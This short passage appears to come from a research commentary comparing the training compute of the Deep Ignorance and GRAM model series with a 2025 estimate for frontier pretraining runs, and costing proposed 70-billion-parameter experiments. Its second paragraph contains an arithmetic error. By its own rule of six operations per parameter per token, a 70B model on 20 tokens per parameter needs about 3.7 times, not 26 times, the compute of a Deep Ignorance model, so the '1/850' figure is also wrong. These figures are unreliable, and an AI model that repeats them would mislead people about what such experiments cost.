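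The gap to leading models is easier to judge in compute than in parameters. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 22,000 times the compute of a Deep Ignorance model and about 170,000 times that of the largest GRAM model, using the usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each training token. The largest GRAM model used only about 10,000 times the compute of the smallest, so extending the GRAM trend to a leading model means extrapolating over a wider range than the series covers.

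Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 26 times as much compute as training a Deep Ignorance model, and a matched pair would need two such runs. Each run would still use about 1/850 of the compute in that 2025 estimate.
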